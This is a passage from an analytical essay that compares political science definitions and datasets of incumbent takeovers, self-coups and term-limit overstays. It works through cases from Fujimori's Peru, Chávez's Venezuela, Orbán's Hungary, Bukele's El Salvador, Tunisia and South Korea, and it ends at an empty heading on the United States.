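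Zhu's dataset records when each leader took office, when the decisive event happened, when the extra time began and when the leader left. For Fujimori, the extra time runs from July 1995 to November 2000, a little over five years. Archigos lacks this useful information. But Zhu assumes one overstay per leader in the statistical analysis and puts further attempts in a notes field, so the 1993 constitution and the later law appear as a single event.

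Supporters of the strict definition would say that the army's tanks in April 1992 made what followed possible. Zhu would reply that Fujimori needed those tanks to stay in office beyond 1995. Both may be right about Peru, but they would date the same seizure a year apart, which affects the statistics.

### Presidential democracies and personalist regimes

Zhu estimated the odds that a leader attempts an overstay in a given year, using 78 attempts in about 9,400 country-years between 1945 and 2018. The odds were about twice as high in personalist regimes, where one individual controls the army, policy and appointments, as in dominant-party regimes, where a ruling party controls access to office. In presidential democracies, they were almost five times as high as in dominant-party regimes. The predicted annual rate of attempts is about 1 percent under a dominant party, 2 percent under personalist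 rule and 4.7 percent in a presidential democracy.

The last figure probably exaggerates the danger. The raw data show 27 attempts in 1,642 years of presidential democracy, or 1.6 percent a year, against 0.8 percent under dominant parties and 2 percent in personalist regimes. The two-to-one ratio between presidential democracies and dominant-party regimes is a safer guide. Presidential democracies rank highest only because the model also adjusts for the Polity score, and each extra point lowers the odds by about 9 percent. The model thus compares a presidential democracy with a dominant-party regime that has the same score, and few such pairs exist.

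These rates also depend on how many leaders have a term limit to break. Monarchs have none, and many dictators during the Cold War governed without one. Zhu found the odds of an attempt 55 percent lower during the Cold War than afterward, and notes that many African countries adopted term limits only in the 1990s. Some of the later increase must come from the spread of term limits. Versteeg and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only leaders who reached the end of a fixed term, so their one-in-three figure is a better estimate of how a president facing a deadline is likely to behave.

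### What happens to democracy scores

A country's Polity score falls by about 1.3 points on average in the year of an overstay, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Successful ordinary coups cause a larger initial fall, about 2.1 points, but scores then rise by about 1.9 over the next three years. Zhu finds no such recovery after overstays and describes the decline as sustained.

"Sustained" here means that the score drops and stays down, since the estimated further decline is not statistically significant. In the version of the model that records only whether an attempt occurred, the score falls by 1.2 points and then changes by an estimated −0.15 points over the following three years, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate is compatible with anything from a further fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.6. A full recovery lies outside that range, so the evidence for lasting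 damage is reasonably good, at least on average.

Outcomes vary widely around the average. Belarus's score fell from 8 to 0 after a referendum in 1995 and to −7 after another in 1996. Argentina, Brazil and Colombia stayed at 7 or 8 when their presidents gained the right to a second consecutive term. China's score was already −7 when Xi Jinping removed the presidential term limit in 2018, and it did not change. About two thirds of overstays happen in countries that are already authoritarian, where the score often has little room to fall.

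Peru's score fell before the overstay, which Zhu dates to 1993. It dropped twelve points, from 8 in 1991 to −4 in 1992, then rose to −1 after the new constitution, so the overstay itself appears to coincide with a small improvement. Zhu acknowledges that incumbents often weaken institutions well before they extend their tenure. If Peru is typical in this respect, the 1.3-point average understates the decline over the whole process.

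### Whether overstayers last longer than coup leaders

An earlier version of this work, *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024), reported that leaders who overstayed lasted an average of 10.8 years after their extension began, while leaders installed by coups lasted 5.4. At any given time, a coup leader was 2.42 times as likely to be ousted as a leader who had overstayed. The analysis adjusted for income, growth, population, political violence, the Polity score and the leader's age, but not for the type of regime.

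The final thesis adds regime type to the analysis and no longer finds a significant difference. The raw averages still differ, at 9.4 years against 6.6. In the preferred model, which updates each country's circumstances every year, overstayers face 1.22 times and coup leaders 1.26 times the risk of removal of leaders who came to power by the rules and did not overstay. Neither ratio is statistically distinguishable from 1. Regime type matters far more, with leaders of military regimes about three times as likely to be ousted as leaders of dominant-party regimes, and personalist leaders almost twice as likely.

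The likely explanation is that coups often produce military regimes, which tend to lose their leaders quickly, so the draft attributed to the coup a risk that comes from the type of regime. But Zhu also changed the list of cases and the comparison group, among other things, between versions, so regime type may not account for the whole difference. A simpler model in the final thesis, which holds each leader's circumstances at their starting values, includes regime type and still estimates coup leaders' risk at 1.77 times the ordinary level.

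Adjusting for regime type may also remove part of a coup's own effect, since a coup can create the unstable military regime that later topples its leader. The final result is therefore best read as a comparison between leaders in the same kind of regime. The raw gap of almost three years remains, but the result gives no reason to think that overstaying in itself makes a leader safer.

Both versions also leave out some of the overstayers who fared worst. They count time from the date the original term would have expired, and the final thesis excludes anyone who lasted less than 180 days after that. Mamadou Tandja of Niger forced through constitutional changes in 2009 to stay beyond his term, and soldiers removed him in February 2010, about two months after his original term expired.

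### El Salvador since 2021

Nayib Bukele took office in June 2019 under a constitution that set a five-year term and barred immediate re-election. In May 2021 a new legislature dominated by his party dismissed the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September their replacements ruled that a sitting president could seek a second consecutive term. Bukele won the February 2024 election with about 85 percent of the vote and began his second term on 1 June.

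The legislature went further on 31 July 2025, voting 57 to 3 for constitutional amendments that allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. They also end Bukele's current term in 2027, two years early, so that he can run for a longer one. In January 2025, the legislature had ratified an amendment that allows a single legislature to change the constitution without confirmation by the next.

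The overstay definition fits Bukele's case well. It was clear from the constitution in June 2019 that his last day would be 1 June 2024, and he has been in office past that limit ever since. The strict definition is harder to apply to the same events because a court and a legislature approved each step. Pion-Berlin and colleagues' list includes Bukele only for his failed move against the legislature in 2020, whereas Zhu's criteria cover the changes that kept him in office.

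But the overstay is a late signal. Bukele did not exceed his original limit until three years after the legislature replaced the judges. Zhu's method gives an earlier date, probably the ruling of September 2021, because it records the pivotal event as well as the start of the extra time. It would still handle the 2025 amendments badly. They removed the limit altogether, but the one-overstay rule would record them only as a note on an earlier event. The 90 percent rule would have shown nothing in 2024.

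### Legal extensions and seizures within a lawful term

Permitting re-election is the most common method in Zhu's data and the most open to dispute. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil obtained an amendment in 1997, won a second term and left office in 2003. Zhu's definition requires extra-constitutional means, but the coding includes extensions that followed the constitution's amendment procedure. In Ginsburg and colleagues' view, a president with enough support to pass such an amendment has overcome a default rule in a way the constitution permits.

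Zhu argues, most plainly in *Autocoups Redefined*, that a legitimate change to the rules of succession should apply only to later leaders. If the incumbent benefits directly, the change counts as a breach even if it looks lawful. Bolivia's 1880 constitution provides a precedent, and Ginsburg and colleagues cite it as a possible model for applying amendments only to the sitting president's successors. The test is clear and easy to apply, but it puts Cardoso in the same category as Duvalier, so anyone counting power grabs should examine the 37 re-election cases individually.

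It seems better to judge an extension by whether the body that approved it could have refused than by whether the incumbent gains. In El Salvador, Bukele had strong public support, as the idea of a default rule requires. But the 2021 ruling that let him run again bypassed the amendment procedure, and it came from judges his allies had installed four months earlier. In Colombia, the constitutional court allowed Uribe a second term but refused him a third, and he left.

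Failed attempts raise a different difficulty, because a leader who never overstays leaves no dates to compare. In June 2009 Honduran soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya after he proposed a referendum on whether to consider changing the constitution. His opponents saw the proposal as a first step toward re-election. Zelaya pointed out that voters would choose his successor on the same day as any second referendum, so he could not have benefited. Zhu cites the case to show how hard overstays can be to identify. A coder has to judge what Zelaya intended. Such judgements determine how many failures enter the data, and therefore affect the 77 percent success rate.

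The definition's main weakness is that it deliberately excludes leaders who gain power without trying to extend their tenure. Zhu excluded 229 of the 279 incumbent takeovers on Baturo and Tolstrup's list for this reason. Boris Yeltsin used tanks against the Russian parliament in 1993 and pushed through a constitution with a much stronger presidency. Zhu does not count him as overstaying because he resigned in favour of Putin before his second term ended. Putin, who inherited the stronger presidency, has since extended his own tenure more than once.

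## The view that incumbent takeover is a gradual process

Scholars who study cases like Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary treat a takeover as a gradual process, in which a long series of ordinary laws may concentrate as much power as Fujimori's single decree. Orbán governed from 2010 to 2026, and neither of the definitions above covers how he used the office. He never closed parliament or sent soldiers against a court, and he could not overstay because Hungary has no term limit for prime ministers. Yet in 2019 Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, downgraded Hungary from Free to Partly Free.

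### Small steps with a mandate behind them

The usual starting point is Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which divides the ways that democracies decline into six varieties. Three were becoming rarer when she wrote: open-ended military coups, blatant fraud on election day, and executive coups, her name for self-coups by freely elected leaders. Using Marshall and Marshall's list, she counted five executive coups in the 1990s but only one in a democracy, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. (The list leaves out at least some failed attempts, so both figures are probably low.)

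The other three varieties were persisting or growing. In a promissory coup, the plotters oust an elected government and promise to restore democracy soon. In strategic election manipulation, incumbents tilt the election in their favor long before polling day, for instance by keeping rivals off the ballot. In executive aggrandizement, elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, making it harder for opponents to challenge them. For Bermeo, the defining feature of executive aggrandizement is that each change comes through a vote of some kind or a lawful decree by someone who won a free election, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters.

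Bermeo's main example is Turkey. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election, and parliament passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. A revised penal code in 2004 let prosecutors charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional amendments, which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister control over appointments to the council that supervises judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. A coder who needed a single date could defend any of these years. Marshall and Marshall chose August 2014, which matches none of the changes Bermeo describes.

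Rafael Correa of Ecuador got rid of a hostile legislature, as Fujimori had, but he did it through an elected constituent assembly. In 2007, 82 percent of voters endorsed his proposal for the assembly, which then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking. The following year, 64 percent of voters approved the assembly's constitution.

Bermeo argues that slow changes of this kind lack the "bright spark" that sets off mass resistance. Few people march over district boundaries or the membership of an electoral commission. Judges and journalists are the most likely to object, and a government can dismiss them as special interests or defenders of a discredited old order. Aggrandizement also tends to happen where a majority already supports the leader. She thinks the motive is often partly defensive. For example, opponents had driven each of Correa's three elected predecessors from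 office early, so he had reason to weaken the institutions that had helped remove them.

### Why age protects a democracy from coups but perhaps not from takeovers

If takeovers are slow, lawful and popular, a long democratic record may offer little protection against them. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) tested this by comparing how the risks of coups and takeovers change as a democracy ages. Political scientists call a democracy "consolidated" once it seems safe, but they cannot observe consolidation directly, so Svolik inferred it from the ages at which democracies failed.

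He used a change-point model. In its simplest form, a democracy of age *t* faces an annual risk of breakdown *h*(*t*):

*h*(*t*) = *h*₁ if *t* < *τ*, and *h*₂ if *t* ≥ *τ*

Svolik used the records of past democracies to estimate the risk of breakdown before and after an age *τ*, as well as *τ* itself. If the later risk, *h*₂, is lower than the earlier risk, *h*₁, by a large, durable and statistically significant amount, democracies that survive past *τ* have consolidated. Earlier work had mostly treated breakdown as a single risk. Svolik separated military coups from incumbent takeovers because a combined average could hide different patterns.

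In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), Svolik counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 came by military coup and 27 by executive takeover, and the other eight happened during civil wars or popular uprisings. The annual risk of a coup is about 1 in 33 for a new democracy and falls to about 1 in 200 after roughly two decades. At those rates, coups would end 46 percent of new democracies within 20 years, but only about 10 percent of established ones. Svolik found no comparable drop in the risk of an executive takeover.

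The result for takeovers is the less secure of the two because it rests on half as many cases, and a small sample can hide a real decline. Still, the two best-known recent examples fit it. Venezuela had been a democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and Hungary for twenty when Orbán returned to power in 2010. Svolik also found that takeovers were more likely in new democracies with presidential constitutions or rich natural resources. Venezuela had both features, while Hungary is a parliamentary republic with little oil.

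Takeovers have become more common relative to coups. For *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), Svolik examined 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. He classified 88 as executive takeovers and 46 as military coups. Most of the others reflected civil conflict, political instability or tighter rule by unelected leaders. Since the 2000s, takeovers have accounted for four in five democratic breakdowns by this measure. These figures are not comparable with his earlier ones, because a country can drop from Free to Partly Free without becoming a dictatorship. But takeovers' growing share appears within a single measure, so it doesn't come from mixing definitions.

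Voters could in principle stop a gradual takeover at the next election, but they often don't. To find out why, Svolik and his collaborators asked people in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates, some of whom were randomly assigned to support an undemocratic measure. Supporting such a measure reduced a candidate's vote share by up to 35 percent, but the loss was smaller when the alternative was a candidate whose party or policies the respondent disliked. In Venezuela in 2016, most left-wing respondents chose a left-wing candidate who would keep the electoral commission biased over a right-wing candidate who would make it independent. People may choose differently in real elections, but the results suggest how a leader in a polarized country can keep weakening checks on power without losing loyal voters.

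### One concept for democracies and dictatorships

Bermeo and Svolik mainly study leaders who won elections. Dictators also free themselves from constraints, by sidelining the ruling party or the officers who put them in power, and a separate group of researchers studies this as "personalization". In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) treat power grabs by elected leaders and by dictators as one phenomenon. They define an incumbent takeover as an event in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the constraints on their own power. The definition applies regardless of legality, speed or type of regime, so it can cover Fujimori's closure of Congress, Orbán's expansion of power and Xi Jinping's growing authority in China.

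They give two reasons for studying takeovers in democracies and autocracies together. First, incumbents in both expand their power, often by the same means, such as closing a parliament or getting around a term limit. Second, a long takeover can move a country from one type of regime to the other, as happened in Venezuela. A dataset of democracies would include only the first part of Chávez's rule, and a dataset of autocracies only the rest.

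Other work partly supports this approach. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter also argue for studying personalization as an incremental process across regime types. CNAS's *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024) describes a study of elected leaders' parties between 1991 and 2020, which found that parties built around one person's career have little incentive or capacity to resist when that person expands executive power. Scholars of dictatorship say much the same about ruling parties that lose their independence. In *Elite Support for Incumbent Takeover*, Kavasoglu and Koehler analysed Turkish legislators' speeches from 2016 to 2018 and found that senior figures were less likely than junior ones to endorse the move to a presidential system. The senior figures had more influence to lose and were harder to punish.

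However, merging elected leaders with dictators could produce averages that are misleading about what restrains either group. The people who can stop an elected president include judges and voters, whereas a dictator may face only a few colleagues who risk prison if they object. The erosion of a democracy is also not necessarily an early stage of personal dictatorship. According to *Leaders’ experience and the transition from populism to dictatorship* (Baturo, Kenny and Balta, 2024), populists often use mass support to weaken constraints but rarely go on to establish a personalist autocracy.

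The dataset in *Incumbent takeovers* contains 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, an average of 1.8 events per leader. Baturo and Tolstrup drew on 11 existing datasets and added their own research and coding. Zhu searched the same 279 cases for overstays. The dataset has more than three times as many events as Goldsmith's 147 self-coups, but it covers a longer period.

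Baturo and Tolstrup also estimate three quantities that leader-exit data lack: the year a takeover begins (the onset year), the time from the leader's arrival in office to the onset (the time to takeover), and how long the takeover continues (the length of the spell). On a plain reading, Fujimori's takeover began in 1992, just under two years after he took office. The end of the spell is harder to date, since it could be the new constitution in 1993 or the 1996 law that let him run for a third term.

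With these dates, a researcher can apply the survival analysis usually used for tenure, with the onset of a takeover as the event. Leaders who leave without attempting one are censored. Fujimori's breach would be recorded after two years in office. But the method requires an onset year that coders can agree on, which is easier to find for Peru than for most countries.

### Venezuela from 1999

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in December 1998. On the day he took office, in February 1999, he called a referendum on electing a constituent assembly. The 1961 constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court had already ruled that the referendum could go ahead, and voters approved the proposal. His supporters won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats. In August the assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary,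 which allowed it to dismiss judges, and then took over most of the work of Congress. In December voters approved a constitution that abolished the Senate, lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election.

The next steps took several years. In 2004 the governing majority enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new places with allies. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, which left Chávez's supporters with every seat. In 2007 the government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a television channel that had criticised him. That December, voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that included indefinite re-election for the president. Chávez held a second referendum on indefinite re-election in February 2009 and won. He remained president until his death in March 2013.

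Someone looking for a sudden, illegal act would probably choose August 1999, but an elected assembly took that step and the Supreme Court accepted it. On the overstay view, the breach came when he stayed in office past February 2004, when his original five-year term would have ended. If the takeover is a process, the onset is 1999, the time to takeover is a few months at most, and the spell lasts at least ten years.

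Leader-exit data would show only Hugo Chávez's death in office. A list of coups would show only the attempt he led in 1992 and the one against him in April 2002, when soldiers removed him for about two days.

Svolik notes that throughout the 2000s, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed that democracy is the best system despite its problems, or with similar statements. Many of them also voted for Chávez. They may have seen no contradiction, because he kept holding elections and accepted losing one in December 2007.

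### Hungary from 2010

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote with a small ally in April 2010. The electoral rules then in force turned this into 68 percent of the seats, just over the two thirds needed to change the constitution. The main steps that followed were these:

| Date | Step | Check affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | The governing majority takes control of nominations to the Constitutional Court | Courts |
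| November 2010 | Parliament bars the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws | Courts |
| 2010 | A new Media Council, whose members parliament elects for nine years, begins regulating the press | Media |
| April 2011 | Parliament adopts a new constitution without a referendum | Need for opposition consent |
| December 2011 | A new electoral law halves the size of parliament, redraws districts and ends runoffs | Elections |
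| January 2012 | Judges must retire at 62 instead of 70 | Courts |
| March 2013 | A constitutional amendment annuls the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings | Courts |
| November 2018 | Owners give more than 400 pro-government media outlets to a single foundation | Media |
| March 2020 | Parliament lets the government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no fixed end date | Parliament |

Plenty of democracies have at least one of these arrangements. Britain elects its parliament without runoffs, and many countries set a retirement age for judges. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice both ruled against the new retirement age in 2012, but by then the government had replaced many senior judges. The combined effect became clear in the 2014 election, when Fidesz's vote share fell to 45 percent but it kept two thirds of the seats. Svolik argues that such measures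 rarely violate a core democratic principle individually, but together they tilt the contest toward the incumbent.

The onset is fairly easy to date, since the first changes came within months of the election, but the year Hungary stopped being a full democracy is harder to name. Freedom House downgraded Hungary nine years after Orbán's return, by which time his party had won two more elections.

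### What Hungary's 2026 election implies

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter, led a new party, Tisza, to 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the transition by the pro-democracy group D-Hub. Fidesz fell from 54.1 percent in 2022 to 36.7 percent, and from 135 seats to 52. Turnout was 79 percent.

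After sixteen years of weakening the checks on his power, Orbán could still be removed by lawful means. He was entrenched enough to win three elections after 2010, but not enough to stay in office against a large majority. His exit from office also looks ordinary. Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026) reported in June that Fidesz had re-elected him as its leader, despite pressure from former loyalists for him to leave politics.

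Orbán's majority had written electoral rules that gave a large bonus to the leading party, and in 2026 that bonus went to his opponent. Fidesz turned 54.1 percent of the vote into 135 seats in 2022, and Tisza turned 55.3 percent into 141 in 2026. Orbán had also relied on a divided opposition, but Magyar assembled a coalition of opposition voters, former non-voters and disillusioned Fidesz supporters. *Breaking the Spell* attributes part of Magyar's success to his focus on everyday economic issues and his use of national symbols that Fidesz had treated as its own. This is consistent with Svolik's experiments, because people who shared some of Orbán's views had to give up less to vote against him.

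Orbán's laws and appointees were harder to remove than Orbán himself. Many important statutes, known as cardinal laws, require a two-thirds majority to change, and his appointees had long terms. Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than the two-thirds threshold. With 120, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have had little power to change the president, the Constitutional Court or the media regulator. With his larger majority, he moved fast. Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, describes him turning Orbán's own methods against the system and forcing loyalists out of office, including the president. Euronews' *Tartósnak épült, hónapok alatt omlott össze* (2026) describes Orbán's regime as built to last but collapsing within months. That is a fair description of what followed the election, but Orbán's opponents had needed four attempts to defeat him at the polls.

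Venezuela's experience is a reason not to generalize from Hungary's. In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and Bermeo, writing at the time, cited the result as evidence that power can be "clawed back". But Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, was still president. A Supreme Court full of his allies suspended enough legislators to deprive the opposition of its supermajority, then blocked much of what the legislature tried to do. In 2017 Maduro had a new constituent assembly elected, which took over lawmaking. In Hungary, by contrast, parliament chooses the prime minister, so one election replaced both the legislature and the executive.

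The political scientist Javier Corrales argues in an interview, ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, that erosion need not end in consolidated authoritarianism and that even rigged elections can remove leaders. Hungary is now one of the best examples, but unlike most countries under a gradual takeover, it was an EU member with €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds at stake. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that recovered with similar ones that did not, and finds that incumbents made critical errors in those that recovered. A gradual takeover may therefore be reversible for a long time but still be unlikely to reverse.

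### Telling a takeover from hard politics

Magyar's first months in office show why some scholars distrust such a broad concept. He had a new mandate and a constitutional majority, as Orbán had in 2010. His government has replaced officeholders, reshaped the Constitutional Court and the judiciary, and changed the rules for the media. Someone using a checklist of attacks on independent institutions would mark many of the same items in both years. Even *Breaking the Spell*, which welcomes the change, asks how much latitude democrats should give Tisza as it dismantles the old system.

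The same problem arises in places with no recent strongman. Bermeo says that established democracies routinely change their laws on elections, communications and associations, and that these changes are not antidemocratic in themselves. In 1937, Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding up to six judges to the US Supreme Court, which had been striking down his economic programme. If Congress had agreed, a coder could have recorded either a takeover or a fierce policy dispute that the president won. If the concept covers every such case, a high count of takeovers may mostly reflect how hard elected governments fight over policy. *Why Democracies Survive* makes a related objection to much commentary on backsliding, arguing that norm erosion and institutional gridlock are troubling but do not foretell dictatorship.

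Baturo and Tolstrup's definition counts only events that reduce constraints *significantly*, which excludes a single new judge or a partisan appointment to a broadcaster. But a high threshold can detect a takeover late. Freedom House, for example, did not rate Turkey Not Free until 2018, after Erdoğan had led the country for well over a decade. A low threshold would catch such a case earlier, but it would also include many leaders who later left office without doing much harm. Continuous democracy indices avoid a single cut-off, but anyone who wants to count takeovers still has to choose one.

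A second safeguard is to compare several indicators, as Baturo and Tolstrup could with their 11 source datasets. If independent coders using different rules all record a takeover under the same leader, ordinary partisanship is a less likely explanation. The safeguard is weaker when datasets share sources or copy one another's cases. Indicators also disagree, and Lueders and Lust (2017) found in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes* that results about the causes of regime change often fail to hold when a researcher switches measures. A claim about what leads to takeovers therefore needs testing on more than one list, and with the borderline cases left out.

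Neither safeguard is yet enough to decide how to code Hungary in 2026, because a government can remove its predecessor's loyalists either to restore checks or to escape them. The arrangements it puts in their place will be better evidence. Tisza has promised to spend a year to eighteen months drafting a new constitution with citizens' participation and then put it to a referendum, which Orbán never did with his. It also has the votes to change the electoral rules that gave it 71 percent of the seats for 55 percent of the vote, although changing them would be to its disadvantage.

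## What decides whether an incumbent's seizure succeeds

Fujimori's self-coup in 1992 gave him eight more years in power, while Castillo's in 2022 failed the same afternoon. Both presidents faced a hostile Congress and announced on television that they were dissolving it. Gretchen Helmke, a political scientist who studies Latin America, explains such attempts by what a president could gain from them and lose if they fail. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the army's choice decides the outcome.

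### Why a president would take the risk

Helmke (2017), in *Institutions on the Edge*, treats conflict between branches of government as a failure of bargaining, borrowing from theories of why states go to war. War destroys things that both sides could have divided, so in principle they should prefer a settlement. They may still fight if one side misjudges the other's strength, or if neither trusts the other to keep its word. A review of the book, *Gretchen Helmke*, identifies both causes of conflict in her account of Latin America.

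A president without a majority can offer legislators jobs or policies in return for their votes. But the president gains little from the deal if the legislators can still impeach him or her the next year. By this logic, a president whose legislature has removed several predecessors has a reason to seize power before it can remove another.

As Pion-Berlin and colleagues summarize her argument, a self-coup becomes more likely when the stakes are high and the president cannot make a deal with the legislature, or mistakenly believes that no deal is possible. The president also weighs the risk of punishment, because courts can rule the move unconstitutional and legislators can vote to end the presidency. A simple inequality, much cruder than Helmke's own models, captures most of this. The president attacks if

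*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *D*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of ruling without the other branch, *C* is the cost of punishment after a failure, and *D* is the value of the best deal available. Suppose that *V* and *C* are both 10. A president with a modest deal on offer (*D* = 2) needs better than a 60 percent chance of success. A president who expects to lose office within days (*D* = −8) will act on any chance above 10 percent.

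The inequality helps explain why some attempts look hopeless from the start. Castillo, for example, acted on the day Congress was due to vote on removing him. If presidents in democracies often act out of desperation, many of them will fail whatever the army thinks.

Helmke's earlier article, *The Origins of Institutional Crises in Latin America*, tested a related model on eighteen countries from 1995 to 2005. Crises between branches became more common as the stakes and the attacker's expectations of success rose, and less common as institutions gained legitimacy. The article covers legislatures and courts as well as presidents, and its period begins after the self-coups in Peru and Guatemala, so it is only indirect evidence about seizures like Fujimori's. It also concerns when conflicts start, so the theory still needs an account of what determines *p* to explain who wins them.

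### What the success rates suggest

Pion-Berlin and colleagues attribute the outcome to the armed forces. A president often has no personal means of coercion, and legislators and judges won't willingly obey an illegal order to go home, so the president needs accomplices. Party leaders, judges or a crowd may help, but soldiers are the most valuable because they can make legal retaliation meaningless. Peru's Congress voted Fujimori out in April 1992, but nobody enforced the vote. Pion-Berlin and colleagues criticize Helmke for leaving out the military's role.

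In their data, self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships, 2 of 7 under presidential democracies and 2 of 2 under parliamentary ones. Overall, 22 of 30 attempts succeeded, or 73 percent, excluding a few under monarchies. A gap as large as that between dictatorships and presidential democracies would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But the gap is weak evidence about the role of armies in particular, because a dictator's legislature usually has little power to resist, and presidents in democracies may be more likely to attempt a self-coup when the odds are poor.

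Pion-Berlin and colleagues' comparison of democracies, which discusses nine countries, is a more direct test. In Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, the army backed the president, who succeeded in closing the legislature. In Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, Gambia and the United States, the president lacked military support and failed. El Salvador is the exception, because the attempt there failed despite army support. If military support made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 21 chance that all three successes fell among the four supported attempts.

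This is suggestive, but recoding one case could change it considerably. The counts also imply four successes in democracies, but the text names only three.

### Guatemala and Peru, where soldiers would not enforce the order

On 25 May 1993, Jorge Serrano suspended much of Guatemala's constitution, dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court, and censored the press. He asked the electoral tribunal to call an election for a constituent assembly within 60 days. The plan closely resembled Fujimori's, and the army command at first accepted it.

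The Constitutional Court ruled against Serrano, and the electoral tribunal declined to organize his election. Journalists smuggled out copies of a censored newspaper. Business leaders joined human rights groups and Maya activists in opposing him, and the Organization of American States condemned the move. The army then sided with the court. Serrano tried to recall the Congress he had dissolved, but few members came. He was out of office within about a week and left for El Salvador under military protection.

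His vice-president, Gustavo Espina, then claimed the presidency, but only 44 deputies turned up, too few to swear him in. The Constitutional Court ruled him ineligible because he had supported the self-coup. On 5 June Congress chose Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, who had escaped over the roof of his house when the police came for him.

Castillo's attempt in Peru failed within hours. Shortly before noon on 7 December 2022, he announced that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and setting up an emergency government until a constituent assembly could meet. Ministers began to resign almost immediately. The armed forces and police declined to support him, and the Constitutional Court rejected the dissolution. Congress removed him that afternoon, and his police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy.

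Three years earlier, another Peruvian president, Martín Vizcarra, had dissolved Congress and prevailed. He acted in September 2019, arguing that legislators had in effect refused his government a vote of confidence for the second time, which would have made the dissolution constitutional. Congress declared him suspended and named his vice-president in his place. But crowds gathered outside Congress to protest against the legislators, and the heads of the armed forces met Vizcarra and recognized him as president. The Constitutional Court later upheld the dissolution.

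The side the army chose won in both years, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues would expect. But Vizcarra also had a much better legal argument and more visible public support. The commanders may have followed the law, the crowds or their own preferences, and two cases are too few to tell which.

### Tunisia, where the army kept parliament shut

On 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed Tunisia's prime minister, suspended parliament for thirty days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. He relied on Article 80 of the constitution, which gave a president exceptional powers in the face of imminent danger. The same article required parliament to remain in session, so suspending it was hard to justify.

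Soldiers surrounded parliament and turned away its speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, when he tried to enter that night. The prime minister accepted his dismissal and promised to hand over power. Many Tunisians celebrated in the streets, fed up with a deadlocked parliament during a severe wave of Covid-19. A constitutional court might have ruled on Article 80, but Tunisia had none because its politicians had failed for years to agree on the judges.

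The immediate contest was over by the next morning, though Saied took another year to complete the takeover. In September 2021 he began to rule by decree. The following March he dissolved parliament after its members met online to defy him, and in July 2022 voters approved his new constitution on a low turnout.

The case supports the army explanation, since soldiers physically prevented parliament from meeting. It also fits Helmke's explanation, because Saied had no party of his own and little prospect of working with the legislature, while the lack of a constitutional court and the celebrating crowds lowered his risk of punishment. Fewer people had to cooperate than in Guatemala, partly because there was no such court to oppose him.

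### South Korea and El Salvador, where troops turned out and the president still lost

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the declaration effectively banned all political activity, and Yoon sent troops to bar entry to the National Assembly. The opposition held a majority there and had been blocking his policies. The trial court later found that he had illegally mobilized soldiers and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time", as reported in ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

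The troops went where South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol sent them, and some broke windows and entered the National Assembly's main building. But lawmakers got past the blockade, and about two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it. The constitution requires the president to comply with such a vote, and the Cabinet lifted martial law before dawn. The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. The court attributed the assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

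The army's support for Yoon can't be coded well as a simple yes or no. Soldiers deployed, so this wasn't a refusal like the one in Peru, but many of them did less than their commanders wanted, and some commanders did less than Yoon wanted.

El Salvador raises a similar problem. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call Bukele's armed entry into the Legislative Assembly in 2020 a failure on balance, despite the army's help, because he dropped his threat to dissolve the assembly after the Supreme Court ruled against him. But Bukele never ordered the soldiers to keep the assembly closed, so nobody knows whether they would have obeyed. Fifty armed men stood in the chamber for an afternoon, which is weak evidence that the army would have defied the Supreme Court for years.

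He also had a better alternative to force, because a legislative election was due in February 2021. His party won 56 of the 84 seats, and the new majority was soon able to replace the judges who might have stopped him. In the inequality, waiting a year had a high *D*.

### The United States, where others refused first

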